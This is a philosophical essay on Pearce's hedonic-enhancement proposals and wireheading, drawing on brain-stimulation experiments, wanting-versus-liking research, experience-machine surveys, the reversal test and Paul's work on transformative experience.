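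Psychiatrists have long suspected that hyperthymia is a mild form of bipolar disorder. Karam, Saab and colleagues (2023), in *The role of affective temperaments in bipolar disorder*, tested this by comparing the temperaments of 1,723 patients at an outpatient clinic in Lebanon, 369 of whom had a bipolar diagnosis, with those in a national survey. Unusually high hyperthymic scores did not predict either of the main types, bipolar I (52 patients) or bipolar II (176 patients). Raw scores were linked with bipolar II, but only because of differences within the normal range. About 20% of the general population had high scores, compared with about 8% of the bipolar patients.

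This is reassuring, but a temperament that a fifth of the population has is much more ordinary than the extreme cases Pearce has in mind, about which we know little. Barkhatova, Churkina and Sorokin (2024), in *Typology of hyperthymic personalities with affective phases*, note that data on hyperthymic people are scarce because such people rarely ask for help. Their 50 hyperthymic patients all had mood episodes, so the study doesn't show how most hyperthymic people fare. In *Affective Temperaments and Illness Severity in Patients with Bipolar Disorder*, patients with a mainly hyperthymic temperament had milder symptoms and fewer suicide attempts, but a higher risk of substance abuse.

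None of this research shows whether a person's preferences stay the same when their mood rises. Hyperthymic people differ from others in more than mood. *Relationships between temperaments, occupational stress, and insomnia among Japanese workers* describes them as outgoing, confident, full of ideas and tireless on little sleep. Pearce himself says that the happiest people typically have the most desires, while many depressed people have few. That is a good answer to the fear that happy people would do nothing, but it counts against the claim that mood and desire are independent. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to raise people's mood and compare what they wanted before and after.

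The genetic evidence is more limited. Pearce cites Jo Cameron, a woman in Scotland who feels hardly any pain or anxiety. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

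She lacks a small piece of DNA next to the gene *FAAH* and also has a common variant that weakens the gene. *FAAH* makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average for four comparison subjects. Her son, who has the deletion but not the variant, reports feeling less pain than most people. Her mother and daughter don't have the deletion and seem to feel pain normally.

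Her case shows that someone can be cheerful and active with very little pain or anxiety. But she has often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her own flesh, and she frequently forgets words mid-sentence. She has lost much of the pain signal without gaining the replacement Pearce wants. Her low scores for anxiety and depression also don't show that she feels anything like bliss.

It may also be hard to change one thing at a time. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, a study of the same deletion, reports disturbances in a whole network of genes in the patient's cells. Studies of the common *FAAH* variant have had conflicting results. In *A polymorphism in the gene of the endocannabinoid-degrading enzyme FAAH*, 45 carriers were no less anxious by temperament than 67 people without it, but *Molecular Alterations of the Endocannabinoid System in Psychiatric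 Disorders* describes a study in which the variant was more common among people with higher anxiety and depression scores.

Such results are less surprising if thousands of genetic variants each have a small effect on well-being, as HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)* explains. According to the manifesto, genes account for 40–50% of the differences in well-being between people. That figure covers only people alive today, so it doesn't show whether any combination of genes could take us beyond +10.

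### Grief and other fitting responses

If Pearce fell under a bus, he would want the news to make his friends less happy, since otherwise he would find it hard to think of them as friends. But he doesn't think we should want people we value to suffer on our account. He thinks the most we can properly ask is that their mood drop from very high to less high.

Suppose a widow's mood falls from 95 to 72 and stays there for a year. She thinks about her husband constantly and has little interest in anything else, so she clearly hasn't treated his death as unimportant. But at 72 she still feels far better than any bride does today. If a fitting response to his death only requires a fall in mood proportionate to the loss, Pearce can provide that. If it requires sorrow, and sorrow has to hurt, no mood on the new scale is fitting. Kass, who thinks that someone who can't grieve has not loved, would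 presumably say it requires sorrow.

Pearce warns that evolution has biased our sense of what is appropriate, and he suggests that our desire for other people to suffer is a better example of an inappropriate response. His point seems fair for revenge. But many bereaved people want to feel grief themselves, and would refuse a pill that took it away.

This is a problem for the promise to keep our preferences, because some of them are about our own feelings. If the widow keeps her wish to grieve, she will feel wonderful and be unable to feel the sorrow she wants. Engineers could spare her this conflict by removing the wish, but that would change her preferences. The same would be true of someone who wanted to feel guilty after betraying a friend.

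### Complacency and boredom

Another worry is that discontent drives progress, so people who always felt wonderful would stop trying to improve anything. Pearce replies that motivation depends on the difference between better and worse, wherever the two lie on the scale. He adds that it is depressed people who tend to give up. *Comparing Happiness and Hypomania Risk* reviews research that links happiness with resilience and good relationships, and that suggests happiness helps to cause success as well as resulting from it. These findings concern people within the present human range of happiness, but they count against the idea that misery is the main thing that motivates us.

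Pearce treats boredom the same way. In his posthuman version, a dull activity would feel less interesting than a spellbinding one, but it wouldn't feel bad. Suppose a favourite game gives someone 97 at first and 84 after a thousand rounds, while a new game would give her 93. She has a reason to switch, though she has never been bored in our sense. If this worked, our descendants wouldn't end up like the mind Yudkowsky describes, which replays one experience forever.

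The proposal works for people who are always looking for something better, but many people stop looking when things are good enough. If a man looks for a new job only when work makes him miserable, and nothing makes him miserable any more, he will stay in his job. To preserve his old behaviour, engineers would have to raise his threshold for "good enough" from about 0 to about 85 along with his mood.

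Pearce accepts that a whole civilisation might get stuck, and thinks the risk depends on the kind of happiness. Lifelong serenity, which some meditators seek, might bring society to a permanent standstill. He suggests promoting a more restless and curious kind, which he associates with dopamine, though he warns that it has many pitfalls. He would also like to preserve something like the realism of depressed people, at least in intelligent machines. These precautions are sensible, but choosing between serene and curious happiness partly determines how much people will want new things, so nobody could make that choice and leave all preferences as they were.

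### The need for contrast

Many people think we couldn't appreciate happiness if we never suffered. Pearce cites Brock Bastian's 2018 book *The Other Side of Happiness* as typical of his critics. He replies that the argument would work equally well in reverse. It would be absurd to tell people who have been in pain or depressed all their lives that they can't really be suffering because they have never been happy. If they can suffer without that contrast, it is hard to see why happiness should require one. A life that ranged between +70 and +100 would also still contain contrast.

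This seems like the right reply to the claim that happiness is impossible without suffering. It is a weaker reply to the claim that some kinds of happiness, such as making up after a painful quarrel, depend on suffering. A fall from 95 to 72 and back might produce something similar, but people who value having come through real pain would probably not accept it as the same thing.

Pearce would have a bigger problem if how good an experience feels depended entirely on what we are used to. People who usually felt around 85 would then experience 70 as misery, and moving the scale would achieve nothing. But many people who have been depressed for decades still feel bad, when on this view they would have got used to it and would now feel fine.

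Descendants who had never suffered might lack something we would want them to have. Pearce predicts that they will choose to remain ignorant of suffering. He says a civilisation that lives between +70 and +100 may not want to revisit the +60s, let alone anything below zero. He compares this with his own attitude to cluster headaches, which he urgently wants to prevent even though he doesn't know what they feel like.

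The comparison shows that we can want to prevent a kind of pain we have never had. But Pearce has felt other pains, and can work out from them why cluster headaches matter. Someone who had never felt worse than +70 might say, as we do, that agony is terrible, but have little idea what the word meant. If such people found animals in agony on another planet, they might agree that something should be done but not see why it was urgent.

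## Whether wireheaded successors would be a loss

People often picture wireheads, beings that electrodes keep in constant bliss, as being like the laboratory rats that press a lever over and over to stimulate their own brains. It helps to know what those rats were doing, and whether they enjoyed it, before asking whether a world of wireheads would be a loss.

### The rats and the lever

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds gave a rat brief electric shocks to the brain as it wandered around an open space. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last shock.

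Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, followed this up by letting rats control the current themselves. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* summarises the results. Each of the 15 rats had an electrode in one part of its brain and a lever that switched on the current. Four had electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain. They spent 75–92% of their time responding when the lever worked, and 6–21% when it didn't. Three rats with electrodes elsewhere never responded when the lever worked but sometimes did when it didn't, so they probably found the shocks unpleasant.

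Later experiments measured how strong the effect could be. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that rats pressed a useless pedal about 25 times in the first hour, stepping on it while looking out of the box, and at most about five times an hour after that. When the pedal stimulated the back of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, they often pressed it about 5,000 times an hour. One rat with an electrode further forward pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach another stimulating pedal, and endured far more painful shocks to their feet than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would for food.

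Stimulation was less compelling in some brain areas. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed the lever 1,000 times a day, whether it had access for one hour or all day.

HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* concludes from research of this kind that we never tire of pleasure itself, though we tire of everything else we enjoy. Many of Olds's rats kept stimulating themselves at the same rate for months. This shows that they kept seeking the current, but we need other evidence to show that they kept enjoying it.

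### The human cases

The best-known human case is a young man known as B-19. The psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in his brain and later used them to try to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's report that B-19 stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in three hours, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. He protested whenever anyone took the button away. The 1,200 presses average about one every nine seconds, less than a tenth of the rate of the fastest rats.

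Heath says B-19 reported pleasure, alertness and warmth. But the neuroscientist Kent Berridge points out that Heath never quotes B-19 saying that the stimulation felt good. It made him want sex and want to press the button again, but it never took the place of sex.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, describes a 1986 case of a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She began to stimulate herself compulsively when she found that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the details. At her worst she did it all day, neglected her family, stopped washing, and developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial. Sometimes she begged for someone to limit her access to the device, and then demanded it back. She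 had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. The case makes wireheading look terrible, but her condition is also hard to recognise as bliss.

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a paper about two patients, Heath concluded that patients will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate without getting pleasure from it. One of the two most often stimulated a spot that made him irritable, because he felt he was about to recall a memory but couldn't.

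Other reports are more favourable. José Delgado's book *Physical Control of the Mind* describes 23 patients with schizophrenia who became more alert, and sometimes felt euphoria or pleasure, when doctors stimulated the septal region. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* mentions a study in which 12 of 19 patients with implants got partial relief from pain, and stronger stimulation brought a feeling of well-being and relaxation. So stimulation from some electrodes probably feels good, at least to people who were in pain before.

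None of this evidence is very strong. The patients were few and ill, and we mostly have their doctors' descriptions instead of their own words. Some may not have agreed to take part. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) discusses an experiment by Heath's group on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures, and notes that the researchers never say he consented.

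### Wanting without liking

Berridge's experiments give a better reason to doubt that compulsive pressing is a sign of bliss. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain how Berridge came to separate two things that usually go together: "liking", the brain's pleasure reaction to something, and "wanting", the pull that makes an animal go after it.

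Berridge measured liking by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. At the time, most scientists thought the chemical dopamine produced pleasure, so Berridge expected rats without it to stop licking their lips. In one experiment, researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. But when someone put sugar solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever.

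Electrodes could do the opposite. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats in the hypothalamus, where Olds had found such high rates of pressing. The rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but they showed no more signs of liking sweet food and, if anything, gaped at it more.

People can also want things without liking them. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. More recently, doctors in Germany stimulated the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, in patients with depression. The patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. One of them suddenly said that he had never seen Cologne Cathedral and planned to go, and he went the next day.

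Researchers have also found places in the brain where they can increase liking. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* reviews several of these "hotspots" and adds another. In one of them, a cubic millimetre of a rat's nucleus accumbens, the right opioid drug can at least double the lip-licking that sugar produces. These hotspots would be a better starting point for building a happy wirehead than Olds's electrodes. But the drugs make a sweet taste nicer for a while, which is far from producing endless bliss without any sugar. Pearce accepts that nobody has yet found what pure bliss consists of in the brain.

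The wirehead in the philosophical argument is therefore an idealisation, because we have to stipulate that it really feels bliss. If engineers simply copied Olds's electrodes, they might create a world of beings that always craved more and enjoyed nothing, and hedonists would object to that world as much as anyone.

### The case that nothing is lost

Suppose the wireheads do feel wonderful. For a classical hedonist, the best future is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. On this view, friendships, symphonies and scientific discoveries are rather inefficient ways of producing pleasure.

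A rough calculation suggests how inefficient ordinary human lives might be at producing pleasure. Humanity uses something like 2,000 watts of power per person, and a human brain runs on about 20. If keeping a brain alive in a tank took another 20 watts, the power that now supports one person could support 50 wireheads. If the person's mood averages +2 on a scale that stops at +10, and each wirehead is always at +10, the wireheads together have 500 points of pleasure at any moment, compared with the person's average of 2. A brain also does many things besides feeling pleasure, so matter arranged only to produce pleasure, called hedonium, could presumably do better still. A classical hedonist should therefore think hedonium is the best use of matter.

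Many people find this conclusion disgusting, but HedWeb offers an evolutionary explanation. Evolution made us enjoy things that helped our ancestors survive and breed. Pleasure that wasn't about anything would have been useless to their genes, so we would probably find wireheading repulsive whether or not anything was wrong with it. The best-known wireheads were also rats, which most people think of as vermin, and this adds to the disgust.

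This is a reason not to rely on disgust alone. But evolution also explains why we like pleasure, and hedonists don't take that as a reason to doubt that pleasure is good. They can reply that we know pleasure is good from what it feels like. Someone who loves her daughter might say she knows in much the same way that her daughter matters, and not only the feeling her daughter gives her.

The hedonist can add that the wireheads aren't lonely, bored or afraid, and don't miss anything. If they arrived peacefully as the last ordinary humans died of old age, the change seems to have been bad for nobody.

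Someone can be content even when something has gone wrong for them. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him as contented as a well-fed baby. He isn't unhappy, but we pity him because of what he used to be. But we don't pity a baby for being a baby, and a wirehead who has been one from the start hasn't lost anything either.

So the hedonist is right that wireheading may not be a misfortune for the wireheads. The loss, if there is one, is that something better could have existed in their place. A hedonist can't dismiss losses of this kind, because the argument for hedonium depends on them. If we filled the galaxy with fairly happy humans instead of hedonium, the missing hedonium wouldn't be harmed, since it would never exist, but a classical hedonist would still call the outcome a tragic waste.

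Another problem is who would feel the pleasure. Pearce sees little point in making "blissful mind-dust", separate specks of pleasure that never add up to anyone's experience. He would want hedonium to consist of unified minds. He also suggests that a mind at a constant +100 could have a richness we can't imagine, and that monotony might mean nothing to it. If so, hedonium could be much more interesting than a single unchanging sensation. But unified minds with rich experiences probably need more matter than specks do, so a strict hedonist would accept the richness only if it produced more pleasure than the same matter would as specks.

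### What the wireheads are missing

People who hold other theories of well-being can say what is missing from a wirehead's life, though their answers differ.

An objective-list theorist usually counts pleasure as one good among several, and so would give a wirehead's life full credit for pleasure and almost none for the other goods. The wirehead has no knowledge, because it has no beliefs about anything outside itself. It achieves nothing, because the machines do all the work. It also loves nobody, because it never thinks about anyone else, whereas even a hermit who never sees his brother can think about him and wish him well. A perfectionist would add that wireheads have human brains and never develop most of the abilities those brains could support.

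This seems enough to show that a wirehead has a worse life than a happy person with friends and interesting work, but it doesn't follow that a future of wireheads would be worse. Suppose we give the one person 2 points for pleasure and 7 each for knowledge, love and achievement, which makes 23. The 50 wireheads that could live on the same power have 10 points each, or 500 in total. An objective-list theorist who simply adds up everyone's well-being must prefer the wireheads, unless the other goods are worth hundreds of points per person.

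To avoid this, an objective-list theorist needs a view about how the value of a future depends on the lives in it, as well as a view about what makes a life good. She might say that no amount of mere pleasure can make up for the disappearance of love. Or she might judge a future partly by how good its best or its average lives are. Such views have their own problems. If only the average mattered, for example, adding many happy people to a world of slightly happier ones would be bad. But without some view of this kind, she may still have to prefer a universe full of wireheads, even though she can explain why she would hate to be one.

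Desire theorists object instead that wireheads hardly want anything. If a person wants her garden to grow, her son to recover and her country to stay at peace, the world can go well for her in many ways. If a wirehead wants nothing at all, then on a desire theory its life is neither good nor bad for it, however blissful it feels, and even a galaxy of such beings would have no value.

### A being that wants only its bliss

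The answer is less simple if the wirehead has one desire, that its bliss continue. Some philosophers think it must have at least this desire, because in their view an experience is a pleasure only if the person having it wants it for its own sake. A wirehead with only this desire always gets exactly what it wants.

Whether this makes it better off than we are depends on how we count fulfilled desires. We can compare it with a descendant who has 100 desires, 80 of which come true.

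| What we count | Wirehead | Descendant | Who does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires | 1 | 80 | Descendant |
| Satisfied minus frustrated desires | 1 | 60 | Descendant |
| Share of desires satisfied | 100% | 80% | Wirehead |
| Frustrated desires | 0 | 20 | Wirehead |

The strength of the desire matters too. If we weight desires by strength, a wirehead that wants its bliss a hundred times as much as the descendant wants any one thing scores 100, which is higher than the descendant scores on every line. Engineers could raise this score as high as they liked by making the desire stronger.

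Parfit's addictive drug raises the same problem. Most desire theorists think we don't help someone by creating a strong desire in order to satisfy it. They might count only desires about one's life as a whole, but a wirehead could want its whole life to be blissful. Or they might count only desires about the world outside one's own mind. That would exclude the wirehead's only desire, but it would also exclude your desire to be free of a headache, and satisfying that desire is surely good for you.

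A more plausible reply is that satisfying the wirehead's desire is good for it but is only a small part of what a life could contain. A desire theorist who gives this reply has to consider how many things a person wants, or how varied they are, and not only how many desires go unsatisfied.

Some people would reject this, because they think it is best to want nothing. Pearce mentions the Buddhist idea that desire brings suffering, and says he isn't appalled by the thought of savouring beautiful states of mind forever, though he suspects that our culture disapproves of saying so. If an unsatisfied desire is bad and satisfying it only removes the problem, a wirehead's life has no flaw. But an empty world has no flaw either, so this view gives us no reason to create wireheads.

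### The experience machine

The most famous argument that pleasure isn't all that matters is Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974. You would float in a tank without knowing it and think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Everyone else could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick thought most of us would refuse. He suggested that we want to do things and not only feel as if we are doing them, that we want to be a certain sort of person, and that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

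BLTC points out that a good enough machine could also make you feel authentic. You might spend your life inside it, falsely believing that you had refused to enter and feeling proud of that choice.

Several philosophers have tested whether people would refuse to connect to Nozick's machine, and why. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84% of the people he asked would refuse. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 71% would. So Nozick was right about most people, but some of them might refuse only out of status quo bias.

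To find out, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in a 2010 study. He asked small groups of undergraduates to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now either leave or go back without remembering the conversation. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

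| Choice | Who asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine, or stay out | Weijers | 84% |
| Enter Nozick's machine, or stay out | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown life, or stay in | De Brigard | 54% |
| Leave the machine to be a rich artist, or stay in | De Brigard | 50% |
| Leave the machine to be a prisoner, or stay in | De Brigard | 13% |

We would expect nearly everyone to have left if they all cared above all else about reality, and to have agreed to enter if they all cared only about pleasure.

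We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much status quo bias explains. Suppose some people choose reality whatever their starting point, some choose the machine whatever their starting point, and the rest stay where they are. The 54% who left for an unknown life must belong to the first group. The 84% who refused the machine in Weijers's study include both that group and the people who stay where they are, so the latter make up about 30% of people, or 17% using Hindriks and Douven's figure. On these assumptions, status quo bias accounts for between a quarter and just over a third of refusals, and about half of all people would choose reality whatever their starting point.

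The estimate is crude because it compares different people who answered different questions. Choosing to stay in the machine also needn't reflect a bias. You might stay because you love your husband and can't bear to find out that he was never there. The rich artist's life was no more popular than the unknown one, which suggests that many people wanted to keep the lives they knew rather than have the most pleasant one on offer.

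Weijers also tried to remove the influence of the status quo. He asked what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and whose happiest times had mostly been in the machine. Opinions were split fairly evenly. This weakens the argument that the experience machine refutes hedonism, but it gives hedonism little support, because about half of the people still didn't pick the happier life.

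To test whether the tank and the wires put people off, Hindriks and Douven asked people whether they would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. 53% said they would, compared with 29% who accepted the machine. They asked others about a pill that would improve their overall functioning, and 89% said they would take it. The first result suggests that the machinery does put some people off. But someone who takes a pill can still spend time with her family, so she may feel that she is giving up less of reality. The second result suggests that people are much keener on happiness when it comes from functioning better. This fits well with hedonic recalibration, which would leave people in the world, and less well with wireheading.

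The machine is also much more attractive than an electrode, because it gives you an imaginary life with friends, adventures and things to think about, whereas a wirehead has only pleasure. Even the mind Yudkowsky describes, which relives one experience forever, experiences more than pleasure. Someone who would happily enter Nozick's machine might refuse to be a wirehead because she wants at least to feel that she is in love. So these surveys probably overestimate how many people would accept wireheading.

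BLTC also replies to Nozick that, for many things, there is no fact outside our minds for the machine to get wrong. If a joke makes you laugh in the tank, it really was funny to you. This seems right about jokes, and perhaps about music. It is much less convincing about friendship, because whether there is somebody there who cares about you is a fact outside your mind.

### One wirehead or a whole world of them

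All these surveys ask about one person's life. We might answer differently if the question were about everyone.

Suppose an old man in constant pain, with no living relatives, decides to spend his last years as a wirehead. Many people who would never do this themselves would let him. He knows what he is giving up, and the world still contains plenty of love, music and science without him. If everyone did the same, all of that would disappear. So we can respect each person's right to become a wirehead and still regret the result if everyone used it.

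Consent also differs, because the old man chose his life, while later generations of wireheads would be born into theirs. They would never object, but only because of the electrode. Even a person who freely chose it at first might not be a reliable judge afterwards. The woman in the 1986 case asked people to keep the device from her and then demanded it back. If we had looked only at her demands, we would have thought she was getting what she wanted.

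Even hedonists have a reason to worry about a whole world of wireheads, because no one would be left to notice if something went wrong. A nurse can turn off the old man's electrode if it slips and starts to cause agony. If this happened to everyone at once, only the machines could help, and they might not be able to tell agony from bliss.

In other ways, a whole world of wireheads is easier to defend than one person plugging in. One person may leave behind a daughter who needs him, but nobody is left behind if everyone is a wirehead. Someone who refuses to become a wirehead because she loves her family has given no reason against turning a distant, lifeless planet into hedonium. The surveys didn't measure whether people would mind that.

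Such a world may be hard to reach by free choice because wireheading, as BLTC says, isn't evolutionarily stable. People who refused it would outbreed the wireheads. The wireheads in this scenario avoid the problem only because machines produce the next generation. Somebody must therefore have built those machines and decided that all future humans should live this way, so a world of wireheads would probably result from a policy rather than from many individual choices.

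### A civilisation surrounded by bliss

Pearce mentions a political compromise between people who want hedonium and people who don't. A complex civilisation, whose members' moods rise and fall with events, would live inside a bubble. Outside it, a wave of pure bliss would spread through space, turning matter into hedonium. Pearce says this wouldn't be ideal for a pure classical utilitarian, but would be close enough.

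The hedonist gives up few resources by leaving the bubble alone. By Forethought's estimate, a bubble the size of the Milky Way would contain about one part in 20 billion of the resources we could reach. Fighting over it would be foolish, because even with a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything in a war, the hedonist would lose 20,000 times as much, on average, as by leaving the bubble alone.

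Keeping the agreement is the harder concession for hedonists. Once the wave had filled everything else, the bubble would be the only place where matter produced less pleasure than it could, and nobody outside would be strong enough to punish a broken promise. A strict hedonist would then have a reason to convert the bubble too. The people inside would need either a defence that worked forever or neighbours who cared about keeping promises as well as about pleasure. Hedonium can't make promises, so the agreement would be with whoever controlled the machines that made the hedonium.

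A hedonist would have less reason to turn the people in the bubble into wireheads if they were already very happy. Suppose their happiness ranges from +70 to +100 and averages 85. Turning one of them into a wirehead at +100 would gain only 15 points on average. The hedonist's main remaining reason would be that many more minds could fit into the same space.

How much the other side gives up depends on whether they think more is always better. Someone who believes one flourishing galaxy is almost as good as a billion would lose little. But someone who thinks twice as many rich and varied lives are twice as good would lose nearly everything, and would have no reason to settle for one part in 20 billion when she could ask for half. She would also have to accept that her civilisation could never expand, and that almost everything beyond its borders would remain empty by her standards.

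People who object to hedonium itself would have to concede more than people who merely see no value in it. A desire theorist might consider it as harmless as a galaxy of rocks, but someone who sees it as a mockery of everything worth caring about would have to live near it for billions of years.

Both sides would have to decide what happens when the wave reaches an inhabited planet. A strict hedonist would want to convert the inhabitants too, unless they were already about as happy as matter could be. The people in the bubble could hardly agree, since they would be denying others the protection they asked for themselves. So the hedonists would probably have to leave many bubbles instead of one, though they would still give up very little if life is rare.

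They would also have to agree on when to start. If hedonium turned out to feel nothing, or to be in pain, the wave might be impossible to stop. By waiting a thousand years to find out, the hedonist would lose only a tiny fraction of a future that could last billions of years, and the people in the bubble could get on with their lives in the meantime.

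## Whose preferences should judge a change in preferences

Most people today would not want their descendants to be wireheads. The wireheads, if they wanted anything, would want their bliss to continue, so they would approve of themselves. Similarly, almost any change in what people care about tends to look like a loss by their old preferences but not by their new ones.

We could judge a change in preferences by what we want now, by what we would want if we were well informed and thinking clearly, by what the successors want, or by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

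### What we want now

Judging successors by our present preferences still allows some preferences to change. Someone who likes coffee wouldn't be upset to hear that her great-grandchildren will prefer tea, because she wants coffee only while she likes it. But a father who loves his daughter wants someone to look after her even if he stops loving her. Only preferences like the father's count against successors who lack them. Some of our preferences even favour change, as when a smoker wishes she didn't crave cigarettes.

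But any creature could judge by its own present preferences, including one that seems to lack something. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes valuing other minds by how similar their experiences are to human ones. A commenter imagines aliens who reason the same way. They know what it is like to be stabbed but have never felt anything like burning or drowning, so they try to prevent stabbings but see no reason to save humans from fires. If they had no sense of humour, they would also think ours worthless.

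The post's author replies that nobody could show such aliens to be objectively wrong, and that a world where nobody valued humour seems acceptable. The reply is easier to believe about humour than about pain, because a burn hurts whether or not the aliens can imagine it. We may be ignoring something equally important in minds unlike ours.

### Testing for status quo bias

We may also prefer our present wants only because we are used to them. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had a much more reliable supply. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose their own unreliable service and 5.8% chose the reliable one.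 Unless the groups had very different needs, many people must have favoured whatever they already had.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to detect this bias:

1. Find a quantity, such as average intelligence, that people think it would be bad to increase.
2. Ask them whether it would also be bad to decrease it.
3. If they say yes, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
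4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

If a quantity can vary widely, there are usually few levels at which a small increase and a small decrease would both make things worse. It would be a coincidence if the current level were one of them.

Sometimes there is a good answer. Evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. Switching may cost too much, as adopting the metric system might in the United States. The change may be too risky, or we may think we owe benefits only to people who will exist whatever we do. Bostrom and Ord argue that none of these answers works for intelligence.

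They add a second test. Suppose a poison gets into the water and slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors use a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison begins to fade, which will leave people cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop this. But then it is hard to explain why using the therapy without the poison would have been bad.

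We can apply the same tests to Pearce's proposal to raise everyone's mood. Few people would want to lower the average mood, so those who also oppose raising it should explain why the present level is right. They might answer that a small rise would be fine but +85 would make grief impossible. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a best point. The test also works only for things that vary continuously, so we can't use it to compare our aims with those of the alien AIs.

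Another difficulty arises when the quantity is itself a preference. Suppose a woman cares about honesty exactly as much as she thinks people should. She will think it worse if people cared either more or less. This needn't be a coincidence or a bias, since she judges both changes by her own view of honesty. But someone who cared half as much could say the same about their own level of concern, so her answer doesn't show that hers is right.

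### What we would want if we knew better

We could try to correct our preferences by asking what we would want if we were fully acquainted with the successors' lives, as the dispositional theory of value suggests. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that we can find this out in advance.

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love their new lives, and that you can't understand why until you join them. But Dracula's bite may have twisted their desires. Paul calls an experience transformative if you can't know what it is like until you have it and it changes what you care about most deeply. She thinks having a child, going to war or emigrating can be transformative. You can't make these choices by comparing what the two lives would be like for you, because you don't know what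 one of them would be like, or who you would be when you lived it.

Some philosophers think we can know more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's point that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling already has some idea what being a parent is like. Other critics imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, so it seems rational to look. Paul replies that if helping with the sibling taught you enough, you have already had the transformative experience. She also thinks choosing authentically means valuing the experience for yourself, so you can't just rely on other people's ratings. Those ratings are also weaker evidence if the experience changed people's standards, as it might with vampires or wireheads.

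Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, say that transformative experiences limit our ability to plan together as well as individually. Paul suggests that individuals can choose such an experience for what it will reveal. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she says that even choices that lead to hardship "are not without revelation". Revelation is a good reason for one person to move abroad but a poor one for replacing humanity, because most of the people who made the choice would be dead before anyone learned what it revealed. The wireheads would also have no way to compare their lives with ours.

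Even if we could imagine a perfectly informed judge, we would still have to decide which of our ways of thinking are mistakes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses someone who could pay £200 a month into a pension but pays £140 because he cares very little about his life after retirement. If this is irrational, a corrected version of him would pay more, but if it is just what he values, the corrected version would still pay £140. In the same way, Cohen's attachment to existing things could be a bias that a clear thinker would lose or a value that she would keep. The idealised judge will care about humanity in particular only if we have already decided that caring about it in this way isn't an error.

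### What the successors want

Judging successors by anything except their own preferences may seem arrogant. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar standard for nudges, which are small changes in how a government or company presents a choice, such as putting the healthy food at the top of a menu. Under their standard, a nudge is acceptable if the person, well informed and thinking clearly, would judge afterwards that it had made them better off.

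Pettigrew describes a case where judging a change in preferences by the preferences it produces gives the wrong answer. He imagines that he prefers not to have children, but the government nudges him into adopting one. He comes to love the child and is glad about the nudge. But he is glad only because the nudge changed what he wanted, so his approval doesn't show that the government was right to interfere.

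He takes a more disturbing example from Elizabeth Harman's work on the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". Deborah has a virus that would make any child she conceived now very likely to get an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months to conceive, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one. She will be glad she didn't wait, but that is a terrible reason not to.

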